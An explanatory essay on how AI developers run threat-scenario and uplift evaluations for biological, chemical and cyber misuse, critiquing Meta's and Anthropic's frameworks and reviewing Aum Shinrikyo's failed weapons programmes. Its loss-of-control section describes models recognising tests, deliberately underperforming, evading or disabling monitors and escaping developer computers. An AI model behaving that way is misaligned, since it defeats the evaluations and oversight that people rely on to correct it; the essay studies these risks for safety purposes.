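# Threat scenario evaluations and real-world uplift: can a simulated pathway measure the risk of a catastrophe?

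## What a threat scenario evaluation is

A threat scenario evaluation tests how much an AI model contributes to carrying out a threat scenario, or a safe stand-in for one. A threat scenario describes how a given actor might use a model to bring about a catastrophe or an essential part of one. For example, a small group might consult a chatbot while trying to start an epidemic. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, run these tests mainly for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. Each has also published a safety framework, a policy that sets out what it will do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. The tests supply much of the evidence for decisions under those policies.

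Anthropic reported a typical case in the May 2025 system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The company hired outside participants and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group of eight to ten people had basic internet access, and a second group of the same size also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude group averaged 63%, but every participant in both groups made at least one critical error.

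Anthropic then had to decide what a 38-point gap between two sets of documents implied about the chance of an attack. It wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", and activated stricter safeguards as a precaution.

### From a feared outcome to a test

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include the large developers, gives the fullest public account of how developers arrive at such a test. Its reports describe its own members' practices, so they are better evidence of what companies do than of whether those practices are enough.

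Developers start with an outcome they fear and work back along the pathway, the whole chain of steps from an actor's intention to the harm, including those in which the model plays no part. Computer security specialists have long drawn up such chains for intrusions and call them kill chains. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), analysts may begin from a catastrophe and ask where a model would help, or from a model's abilities and ask how somebody could misuse them, and good practice combines the two.

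A pathway is still too general to test, so analysts narrow it to a threat scenario by fixing one actor and one route. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that a scenario name the actor, the weaknesses in the target, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage. Analysts then look for the bottlenecks, which are the steps that would stop this actor and that a model might help the actor get past. An enabling capability is an ability that a model must have before it could make the scenario feasible. Meta's framework gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example.

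Developers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, which is safe and legal but draws on the same ability. They score performance on the task and compare the score with a threshold, a level set in their policy at which they must investigate further or add safeguards. The invented example below has two different actors behind the same kind of outcome.

| Stage | Small group without training | Skilled, well-funded group |
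|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A deliberate outbreak of a known disease | A deliberate outbreak of a new disease |
| Pathway | Intention to harm; nearly every step is unfamiliar | Intention to harm; most steps are routine |
| Threat scenario | A few people with a year and some savings use a chatbot to learn laboratory work | A state programme uses a model to speed up its design work |
| Enabling capability | Coaching beginners through practical difficulties | Useful ideas that specialists would not have had, or would have had much later |
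| Proxy task | Beginners attempt a standard procedure on a harmless organism | Specialists solve a design problem about a harmless organism |
| Score | Share of beginners who finish | Time taken, and quality as judged by reviewers |
| Threshold | Beginners with the model do as well as trained technicians | Specialists with the model need half the time |

The group in the first column would need tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in words. A written quiz would not measure this skill. The natural test is a wet-lab trial, in which participants do physical laboratory work with or without a model. The group in the second column already has the skill, so a trial with beginners would reveal nothing about that group. The cyber equivalent of the laboratory is a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks.

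Because the two tests measure different things, a model can reach one threshold and stay well below the other. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4 to be near its threshold for people with basic science degrees and far from its threshold for state programmes. Most effort so far has gone into the first kind of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum observes in its 2026 cyber report that company frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled attackers, though these attackers may be able to do the most damage.

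Tests also differ in how much of a scenario they cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts them into three types. A relative capability assessment involves no scenario and compares a new model's general scores with an older model's, which the company already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests one enabling capability. In a threat simulation assessment, participants or the model work through a long stretch of the scenario, often with a comparison group without access to a model. The Forum considers simulation the most direct widely available measure of risk, but it costs so much that developers may not be able to repeat it for every model.

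### Uplift, and what it is measured against

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. It can be a difference or a ratio, and the choice can change which task looks more alarming. Suppose 40 of 100 beginners succeed at an easy task without a model, and 80 of another 100 succeed with one. The difference is 40 percentage points and the ratio is 2. On a hard task, 1 in 100 succeeds without the model and 5 in 100 succeed with it, so the difference is only 4 points but the ratio is 5. For a fixed number of groups attempting a task, the difference determines how many more succeed, and the ratio is the factor by which the number of successes grows.

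Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the standard measure:

$$U = \frac{\text{score of people with the model}}{\text{score of people alone}}$$

An uplift ratio has no units, which has been given as a reason to use it to compare unlike tasks. Such comparisons are limited, because the highest possible ratio depends on how well people do without the model. Anthropic treated an uplift of 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, as the threshold for significant additional risk, and 2.8 times or less as acceptable. The internet group in its trial averaged 25%, so a perfect score with Claude would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 0.75. If raw uplift means the difference between the two averages, no model could have reached either threshold for significant risk in that trial.

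Small groups also make the ratio less certain. Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 points, and at the extremes of those margins the ratio ranges from about 1.3 to about 6.3. The reported ratio of 2.53 was just below the acceptable limit, and Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rely on.

The ratio becomes infinite when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag that the model has made something newly possible. That is a sensible warning, but ten failures in ten attempts are also consistent with the comparison group having a true success rate as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for a third arm in which the model does the task by itself. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether the participants and the model achieved something together or the participants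 just passed on the model's answer.

Every measure of uplift depends on the baseline, meaning what the comparison group may use. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the internet as the baseline on the grounds that it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. But older models are now easily accessible too. If beginners score 10% with the internet alone, 30% with last year's model and 36% with the new one, the new model's uplift is 3.6 times over the internet but only 1.2 times over last year's model. Both figures are correct, because the first measures the combined effect of all models so far and the second measures what this release adds.

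Companies have chosen different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, while Amazon used whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time. A moving baseline can miss risk that builds up over several releases, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If five releases in a row each have an uplift of only 1.2 over the one before, the total uplift is about 2.5. A baseline fixed to one year captures this accumulation, but every year it becomes less representative of what an attacker could find without the new model. The Forum leaves the choice open.

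### What a score supports

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A grading scheme for written plans may reward completeness and organization, which a chatbot easily supplies, as much as it rewards understanding of the problem. External validity is whether a result holds for people, settings and times other than those tested. A result from paid volunteers who had two days may not hold for committed attackers who have a year.

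A trial can overestimate or underestimate what attackers could do. The Frontier Model Forum points out in its report on capability assessments that a well-run trial removes obstacles that attackers face, because the organisers give participants a clear goal and, in a wet-lab trial, a laboratory and materials. But attackers can combine several models with different strengths, or wait for better tools released after the test.

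Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing the proxies themselves by checking whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar safe tasks. They suggest accepting a proxy if it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation. That threshold is low for such a serious use, because up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained and nobody may run the most important comparison, which is with the dangerous task itself.

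A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or further training to draw out a model's full ability. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal lowers the score just as a lack of knowledge would, even when an attacker could get around it. Developers therefore test versions that rarely refuse. How much more elicitation is enough depends on a judgement about what the actor in the scenario could manage.

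These problems affect rule-out and rule-in differently. A developer rules out a risk when it infers from a model's failure on a test that the risk is absent, and rules it in when it infers from the model's success that the risk is present. For a set of virology tasks that Claude carried out alone, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as grounds for ruling out its concern and a score above 80% as grounds for ruling it in, with further testing in between. Rule-out is only as reliable as the elicitation and the choice of bottleneck. In the Forum's example, a model that fails a test of inventing new threats might still help with a known one. Rule-in requires that an actor could also get through the rest of the pathway, most of which the test leaves out.

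Anthropic was between the two with Claude Opus 4, because it had not shown that the risk existed but could not rule it out. This explains how Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found no strong evidence in such tests that models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but still called the company's precaution largely justified.

### Thresholds on capabilities, outcomes and risk

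The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes thresholds by what they refer to. A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as giving a beginner reliable expert guidance. An outcome-based threshold starts from an intolerable result and a set of threat scenarios that lead to it, and asks whether the model would uniquely enable one of them. A risk threshold is a number, the probability of a harm of a given size. (Some policies also use the amount of computing power spent on training, as a first filter for which models to examine.)

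In practice the categories overlap. The Forum's 2026 list of cyber thresholds classifies Meta's as outcome-based, yet one of them is the automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, which is a capability. The list puts Google DeepMind's under capability thresholds, even though it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Testing a model alone cannot measure expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

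Risk matters most in the end, but most company thresholds concern capabilities because, according to the Forum, capabilities are easier to measure. Aviation regulators can set a permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records of past flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have almost no record of the harms in question, and they face adversaries who choose their methods.

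The same uplift can imply very different levels of risk. Suppose that a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 2% to 10%. If ten groups make a serious attempt every decade, the expected number of successful attacks per decade rises from 0.2 to 1. If only one group tries per century, it rises from 0.002 to 0.01. The risk differs a hundredfold because the number of attempts differs, and testing the model doesn't measure that number. To estimate risk from uplift, a developer needs a risk model, an explicit calculation of the probability and size of harm from estimates for each step of the pathway. The Frontier Model Forum reports no agreed method for making one.

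### The parts of a pathway outside the model

An attacker must first want to cause mass harm and keep wanting it through months of setbacks. Unless they work alone, they must also recruit others, any of whom may quarrel, leave or inform the police. They need money. A biological or chemical attack also requires materials, some of which suppliers control, as well as equipment and a place to use it. Even a cyberattack may require accounts and servers that the attacker cannot easily explain. The attacker also needs knowledge and practical skill, and must keep the plan secret from the first purchase to the final day.

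To cause harm, an attacker with a finished weapon or working malicious software must still deliver it, which means getting it to the target so that it works there. Defences such as purchase checks, police work and up-to-date software may stop the attack at that point or earlier.

A model can affect several of these parts. The Frontier Model Forum lists help with acquiring materials and with releasing an agent among the abilities that developers should test for, and in computer security the defenders have models too. But the usual trial doesn't test what happens in these parts, such as whether the supplier ships the order or the recruit keeps quiet. It also leaves out the response after an attack, when a hospital that recognises an unusual illness early, or a company with working backups, can keep the damage far below what the attackers intended.

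## Reasoning from a tested step to a catastrophe

A developer can't learn anything about a catastrophe from testing one part of the pathway without an argument that connects the two. Meta (2025) set out such an argument with unusual openness in version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, published that February.

Meta listed six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons, and wrote one or two threat scenarios for each. One outcome is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, a small group of such people becomes able to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently.

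According to Meta, each scenario describes "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway". Meta concluded that if a model can't enable the scenario, nobody can use the model to bring about the catastrophic outcome, because the essential part is still a barrier. The outcome may still be out of reach even if a model can enable the scenario, because attackers still face other barriers.

Meta applied similar reasoning to enabling capabilities, which it tested first in what it called an "absence validation test". It tested the scenario itself only if the model did well enough. A low score on biology questions could therefore end the inquiry, even though two inferences separated that score from the outcome. Experts decided what counted as good enough, because Meta thought that existing tests could not justify a fixed pass mark.

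The argument is valid if the scenario is necessary for the outcome. But Meta also described its scenarios as "potentially sufficient" to produce the outcome, and a sufficient scenario is not necessary if another could produce the same outcome. Some of Meta's scenarios seem to be alternatives of this kind. For the spread of high-impact weapons to skilled groups, in one scenario the group obtains and produces a dangerous agent, and in the other it improves a weaker one. A group that can do either does not need the other, so a model's failure on only one of them does not rule out the outcome.

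### What the rule-out takes for granted

The tested part must be essential on every route to the catastrophe, including routes nobody has thought of. Engineers who study industrial accidents draw fault trees, diagrams that start from the accident and branch back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that a safety case, unlike a fault tree, does not aim to map every possible failure. Meta's inference has the form of a safety case but needs the kind of map a fault tree provides, because a single route around the tested part defeats it. Meta admits in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first version in April 2026, that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

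The testers must also have drawn out the model's full ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies an inference much like Meta's to cyberattacks, moving from a risk model to proxy tasks and then to test results. The template requires a developer to show that the model can't raise one class of attacker to the level of the class above, and to explain why a failed test is sufficient evidence of inability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a hypothetical argument of this kind for defeaters, which are conditions under which a step of the argument would fail, and found the argument incomplete. The paper assessed a sketch, not any company's model, but Meta's version leaves more of its steps unstated than the sketch does.

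Meta's approach to elicitation improved between the two versions. In 2025 it promised to test the model with the tools a given attacker could find at the time. The 2026 version also includes versions of the model that do not refuse requests, software that lets the model act on its own, large computing budgets, and a review of the test records for failures that a tester could easily fix. If Meta might publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and modify), it adds further training in the dangerous subject. These measures are substantial, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can still wait for better tools.

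The weakest premise is that nobody else can supply the missing part. Suppose a model is useless for laboratory work but very good at planning and purchasing. A group that includes a trained biologist may need exactly that help, and the model's failure in the laboratory test would not matter to them. Another model could also help with the laboratory work. Meta's conclusion holds only if nobody who might use the model for the other parts can complete the essential part some other way.

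Meta had a partial defence in its rule that an outcome must be "net new", meaning that attackers cannot currently bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill. If so, something must be blocking them, but the rule doesn't establish that it is the tested part, and different things may block different groups. In 2026 Meta added that it may examine what a model can do when someone divides a task between it and other models. That addresses part of the problem, though "may" is a weak commitment.

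A well-tested model that fails at an essential step can't by itself get someone past that step. It may still raise the danger by helping with other steps, if that person has another way to complete the essential one.

### The arithmetic of a chain of steps

An invented example makes it possible to say how much more danger a result implies. Suppose that a pathway has five steps, all of them necessary, and that each probability below is the chance of passing a step for a group that has passed the earlier ones:

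$$P = p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5 = 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.0015$$

Fifteen in ten thousand attempts at the whole pathway succeed, a chance of 0.0015. A trial then finds that a model doubles the chance of passing the third step, from 0.1 to 0.2. If nothing else changes, the chance of completing the whole pathway also doubles, to 0.003. The table compares this case with four others that each change one assumption.

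| Invented case | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model doubles step three and nothing else changes | 0.0015 | 0.003 | 2 | 0.0015 |
| Step four is really 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 2 | 0.000005 |
| The extra groups pass step four at 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.002 | 1.33 | 0.0005 |
| Every group has five tries at step three | 0.0061 | 0.0101 | 1.64 | 0.0039 |
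| The model raises every step by a quarter | 0.0015 | 0.0046 | 3.05 | 0.0031 |

The trial did not test step four, and the figure of 0.3 was a guess. If the true figure is 0.001, the ratio is still 2, because step four appears in both totals and cancels out. But both totals, and the difference between them, are 300 times smaller. Two analysts can agree about the trial and still disagree by a factor of 300 about the danger, and repeating the trial with more people wouldn't reduce their disagreement.

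The ratio changes if the groups that pass step three only because of the model are weaker than the rest. This is quite likely, since they would otherwise have failed. For example, out of 1,000 attempts, 100 groups reach step three. Ten pass it without the model, and ten more pass with its help. If the first ten each have a 0.3 chance of passing step four and the second ten only 0.1, the second ten add a third as many successes as the first. The total rises to 0.002 and the ratio falls to 1.33.

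The ratio for the whole pathway can also be higher than the trial suggests, for example if the model helps the newcomers with step four as well. In the last row of the table, the model raises the chance of success at each step by only a quarter, which a small trial of any one step might easily fail to detect, but this triples the chance of completing the pathway. A developer who tests only the most difficult step and finds little effect would miss the overall increase.

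Trials usually give participants a limited time, while attackers can start again after a failure. With five independent tries, the chance of passing step three at least once is

$$1-(1-0.1)^5 = 0.41$$

without the model, and

$$1-(1-0.2)^5 = 0.67$$

with it. Doubling the chance per try therefore multiplies success at this step by only 1.64, although the difference over the whole pathway is larger than before. After twenty tries the two figures are 0.88 and 0.99, and the model hardly matters to so patient a group. This depends on the tries being independent. If one group in ten has the necessary skill and the other nine never will, repetition gains them nothing, and the single-try figures stay correct.

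A model might also save time. If it leaves the chance per try at 0.1 but lets a group make ten tries instead of five, the chance of success at step three rises from 0.41 to 0.65, almost as much as if the model had doubled the chance per try. A trial that allows one try and counts successes would show no uplift.

The ratio therefore carries over from a step to the whole pathway if every route goes through the step, the extra groups do as well afterwards as the others, the model affects no other step, and the trial allows as many tries as an attacker would have. These conditions are demanding, but none of them requires knowing how likely the other steps are. The absolute increase does require it. In the example it is

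$$\Delta P = p_1 p_2 p_4 p_5 \times \Delta p_3 = 0.015 \times 0.1 = 0.0015$$

and the factor of 0.015 comes entirely from steps that the trial left out.

A trial of one essential step can also give an upper limit on the success rate of the whole pathway, because a pathway can't succeed more often than any of its essential steps. If no more than one group in a thousand passes step three with the model, no more than one attempt in a thousand can succeed overall. This is the essential-part argument in numerical form, and it holds even if some groups pass the step. But showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Trials with a few dozen participants are far too small for that. They can support a claim that the model doesn't make the step easy, but any stronger reassurance needs other evidence.

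### The number of attempts

These probabilities are per attempt, but a model can also change the number of attempts. If ten groups try in a decade, each with a 0.0015 chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.015. If the model doubles each group's chance and also persuades five more groups to try, the expected number is 0.045, which is three times as high.

The five additional groups may be less capable than the first ten. If each had a chance of 0.001, they would bring the total to 0.035. A model could also reduce the number of attempts, for example if its developer detects and reports suspicious users, or if potential attackers believe that it does. A trial can't measure any of this, so the number of attempts has to be estimated from history, intelligence or judgement. Some researchers include it in formal risk models with expert estimates for each step.

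Risk also depends on the size of the harm. In 2026 Meta added a scenario in which a model helps unskilled groups "increase the potential impact of otherwise low-impact attacks". Such a model could raise the expected harm without changing the number of attempts or their chance of success.

### The search for remaining barriers

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the Critical level if it uniquely enabled a scenario and Meta could not otherwise mitigate the risk. Meta promised to stop development at that level. Staff would then reduce the risk as far as they could and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If they found one, they would add a new scenario about it to the framework and repeat the assessment, after which the model could move down to High. If they found none, development would stay halted until they had adequate safeguards.

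The rule follows from the argument because, if enabling an essential part does not make the outcome feasible, it is reasonable to check whether the outcome is feasible before giving up a model. Even after reclassifying a model as High, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to Moderate, so the search mainly affected whether development could continue.

The invented example shows a weakness in this rule. If a model makes step three certain, the chance of completing the whole pathway rises tenfold, from 0.0015 to 0.015. Staff look for remaining barriers and find step two, which only one group in five passes. If a later model makes step two certain as well, the chance is 0.075, fifty times the original, and steps one, four and five are still barriers. A classification based on whether any barrier remains would treat these situations alike until the last barrier was gone.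 The original risk was low because there were several barriers, and the rule does not count how many Meta's models have removed.

Timing is also a problem, because Meta would write the new scenario after the model had passed the old one, when the company had already spent a great deal on the model and had an obvious reason to find a barrier. Meta could have listed all the barriers in advance, with the evidence for each, and then it would only have had to check the list. A barrier may also not last, because a supplier may relax its checks or a later model may help with the step in question. Meta could respond by changing the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights.

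### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

The 2026 version changes the description of Meta's scenarios, which now "endeavor to simulate and measure the end-to-end pathways toward an outcome". Testing the whole pathway would be an improvement, because it would detect a model that helps a little at every step, as well as effects that carry over from one step to the next. Identifying which part is essential would also matter less.

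The tests that Meta describes do not go that far. Its main scenario for unskilled groups still ends when they have acquired enough scientific ability for complex chemical or biological work, long before any attack. Meta removed the words "and operational" from that scenario and dropped a separate one about carrying out laboratory protocols, though it added knowledge of operational methods to its examples of enabling capabilities. The cyber tests come closer, and in one the model has to break into a simulated corporate network and reach its goal without setting off an alarm. But Meta's list of harder tests also includes the automation of any single step that currently holds attackers back, so in practice it still infers the risk of a whole attack from tests of its parts.

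Testing the difficult steps separately is sensible, because a model that can do four steps out of five fails an end-to-end test just as completely as one that can do none, even though a person could supply the missing step. But in the new version, Meta no longer says that a scenario is only part of the pathway, and so no longer warns that success on a scenario may not make the catastrophe possible. Meta now writes that by testing for a substantial contribution to a scenario, "we measure how our model can realize an outcome", which is a stronger claim than its tests can support.

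The other large change concerns how much the model must contribute. In 2025 the test for the Critical level was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which Meta defined as being an essential controlling factor, so that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Suppose that two companies release equally capable models in the same month and an attacker could use either. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the attacker could have used the other, even though the attack could not have happened if neither model had been released.

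The old test also depended on how narrowly Meta described a scenario. Several of its cyber scenarios specify an attack at significantly less than the black-market price. If a model reduces the cost of an attack from a million dollars to a hundred thousand, the attack was already possible, so the model's help is an uplift and belongs at the High level. But if the scenario specifies an attack for a hundred thousand dollars, the model has uniquely enabled it, and the same help is Critical.

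For the High level, and for one of the two ways to reach Critical, Meta now asks whether the model could "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor. Both of the equally capable models would qualify. The model in the invented example that doubled the chance of success presumably would too, since only half of the successes with the model would have happened anyway. Uplift is a change in probability, and the new test fits that much better than the old one did. But the new test is vaguer, because "material" could mean a factor of 1.1 or a factor of 5, while the old question of whether the outcome would have happened without the model has an answer in principle.

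Meta reduces the vagueness with some numerical thresholds, though they apply to proxy tasks. In cybersecurity it starts with simple exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a program. If the model's chance of solving an exercise within ten tries is 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and goes on to harder tests. If all the exercises were equally difficult and the tries independent, a 75% chance over ten tries would mean about a 13% chance on each. That is a low bar, which is appropriate for a first filter, and counting ten tries allows for attackers trying again. For chemical and biological work Meta compares models with specialists where it can, and sets thresholds at the level it believes would remove an existing bottleneck.

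Meta also changed what happens after a model reaches a threshold. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" at the Critical level, and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" at High. Meta also dropped the formal search for remaining barriers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the new version, called it "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description is fair for detecting danger but harder to defend for the consequences, because a model can now reach the highest level and remain in development once Meta has validated its safeguards.

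However, the old promise may not have constrained Meta much. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued when the first version appeared that Meta could easily avoid ever triggering "Stop development", either by narrowing the planned deployment or by pointing to safeguards so strict that the model would be safe but much less useful. If so, Meta has mainly given up a condition it was unlikely ever to meet. The change at the High level is smaller than it looks from the labels, since the 2025 version also let Meta reduce the risk with safeguards.

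With the lower bar, safety depends more on the safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) both describe models that Meta released with protections because it could not rule out that they would reach the High level without them.

The reasoning about barriers still holds in one case. Meta leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its catastrophic outcomes for now, reasoning that in the nuclear case the strong bottleneck is access to materials, not expert information. This applies the essential-part argument to a part that a model seems unlikely to supply. It is stronger than the laboratory version because the barrier is physical and states guard the materials closely. It would weaken if models became good at helping people obtain them.

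### Control mechanisms that many pathways share

The 2026 version also covers loss of control, by which Meta means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have significant real-world effects, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Loss of control does not require a human attacker, and Meta doubts that anyone could list the possible harms in advance. It therefore looks for control mechanisms that would have to fail in many different pathways to harm, rather than starting from a list of catastrophes.

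Meta chose the ability to evaluate a system before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. Evaluation could fail because AI development moves faster than the testing, or because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Monitoring could fail because the model disables or evades its monitors. Meta starts with a short screening test for each. For example, it checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or carry out a second, conflicting task alongside its main one. A model that passes any of these tests goes on to more realistic ones.

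This is another search for an essential part, but Meta treats the later steps in the opposite way. In the 2025 argument about weapons, passing the tested part led to a search for further barriers. For loss of control, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, because it thinks it unrealistic to expect a system outside human control to always work as intended. In the terms of the invented example, this sets the probability of every later step to 1, so the test needs no estimate of those steps and errs on the side of caution. The test can't distinguish a failure that would lead to disaster within a week from one that engineers would notice and repair, although Meta's definition excludes cases in which people could regain control.

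Even with the cautious assumption, the tests don't rule out every pathway. Meta writes only that many pathways go through the same mechanisms, and it names two others that it can't yet test for properly. People may gradually lose the capacity to oversee systems they have come to depend on, or a model may escape the computers the company runs it on. A model could pass every test of evaluation and monitoring and still be dangerous by one of these routes.

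In misuse tests, the human attacker supplies the intent to cause harm, but for loss of control the model's own tendencies matter, so Meta measures these as well as the model's abilities. In Meta's illustrative example, a capable model would have to score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty. That threshold is hard to translate into a probability of harm.

A model that can recognise a test also makes the inference itself less reliable. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, compares company frameworks with risk assessment in mature fields and notes that the systems assessed in those fields cannot actively subvert the assessment. If a model deliberately does badly on a screening test, its low score is not evidence that it lacks the ability. Meta partly allows for this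 by counting a model as able to evade its monitors if testers can't rule that out with reasonable confidence. This rightly requires evidence that the model can't evade them, but the confidence has to come from further tests, which the model may also recognise.

### The moving baseline

Risk creep, the build-up of small uplifts over several releases, can escape a rule that acts only on a large ratio. Suppose that five generations of models each raise the chance of passing a step by a factor of 1.3 over the generation before. The total is

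$$1.3^5 = 3.7$$

If the chance was 0.1 before any of the models and each model multiplies it by 1.3, it is 0.37 after the fifth. A company that acted only on a ratio of at least 2 would never act if it compared each model with its predecessor. It would act at the third model if it compared each one with a world without any of them, because the total ratio is by then 2.2. The absolute increase also grows while the ratio stays the same, from 3 percentage points for the first model to nearly 9 for the fifth.

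Comparing a new model with what is already available is right for a single release, because withholding the model achieves little if an attacker can already use an equally good one. The Frontier Model Forum describes frontier frameworks as especially valuable where a model is not merely "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The comparison fails as a policy for the whole industry, because each company can point to the others' models and none is responsible for the total risk.

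Meta's 2025 wording made this worse. An outcome was net new only if attackers could not bring it about "with existing tools and resources", which include existing AI models. Meta also reserved the right to remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. Once any company's model had made a catastrophe feasible, it would no longer have been net new, and Meta could have removed it from the list just when it had become a serious danger.

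The 2026 wording closes this gap by requiring that the outcome be one that attackers can't bring about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The cyber scenarios similarly compare the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. Under the framework, Meta now also assesses models that are likely to be at least as advanced as one it has previously found capable of a substantial contribution, even if they are no more advanced than models already available.

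But Meta left its definition of an uplift study unchanged, so the comparison group still has "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". In 2025, the commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a loophole that would let Meta deploy a model whenever a similarly dangerous one was already available. The 2026 version therefore uses one baseline to decide which outcomes matter and another to measure a model's contribution to them. In the example with five generations, a trial of the last model would find a ratio of 1.3, even though the outcome Meta wants to prevent has become 3.7 times as likely at that step.

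A trial would measure both if it compared a group using no AI, a group using existing models and a group using the new model. The group using existing models should have the ones an attacker could get. A rival's model that refuses most dangerous requests is not equivalent to a model with published weights, whose refusals anyone can train away, even if the two have the same underlying ability.

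## What past biological and chemical attacks show

After a trial of one step, a developer still needs estimates for all the others, and the most direct source is past attempts at real attacks. There have been few. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. One was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and in the other, somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Two cases are too few to calculate a success rate, but investigators learned a good deal about which steps caused trouble in each.

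### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began in the 1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, gradually persuaded his followers that they should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology. The small, untrained group in a typical threat scenario would have far less money and expertise.

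Japanese investigators concentrated on the Aum Shinrikyo cult's chemical weapons because those had killed people. The fullest account of its biological programme did not appear until 2011, in *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Yuki, Hough and colleagues. For that account, a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row.

Aum's biological programme failed completely. Between 1990 and 1993 the group produced tonnes of what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax, and sprayed it at targets that included the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and two US naval bases. No one is known to have fallen ill. Even a member who slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned showed no symptoms.

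Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, it would probably have struggled to grow it. Its spraying equipment was also crude. The think tank that published the study, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a pump that "spouted like a whale" in its news report *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). When the equipment worked, members misjudged the wind.

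Bleek calls the failure "over determined" because several obstacles would each have been enough to stop the group, so help with only one would have changed little. But the obstacles were not independent. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the work, and carelessness tends to make a group fail at every step. A careful group with the same money might have overcome several of the obstacles, so an analyst who multiplied Aum's chances of success at each step, as if they were independent, would underestimate a better-run successor.

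Lack of information only partly explains Aum's failure. The group tested its supposed toxin on mice, saw no effect, and sprayed it anyway. People who ignored their own test would have gained little from a chatbot's correct advice. The leaders also did much of the weapons work themselves, and according to CNAS they exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

Secrecy also greatly hindered their work. The cult avoided the ordinary scientific suppliers of bacteria, apparently for fear that someone would trace the purchase, which made a usable strain harder to get. In 1990 police who knew nothing about the weapons arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities.

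Aum's chemical programme was much more successful. The cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people and making thousands ill. Danzig argued that this was because a suitably trained person can follow a chemical recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", and because the cult could buy what it needed for sarin on the open market.

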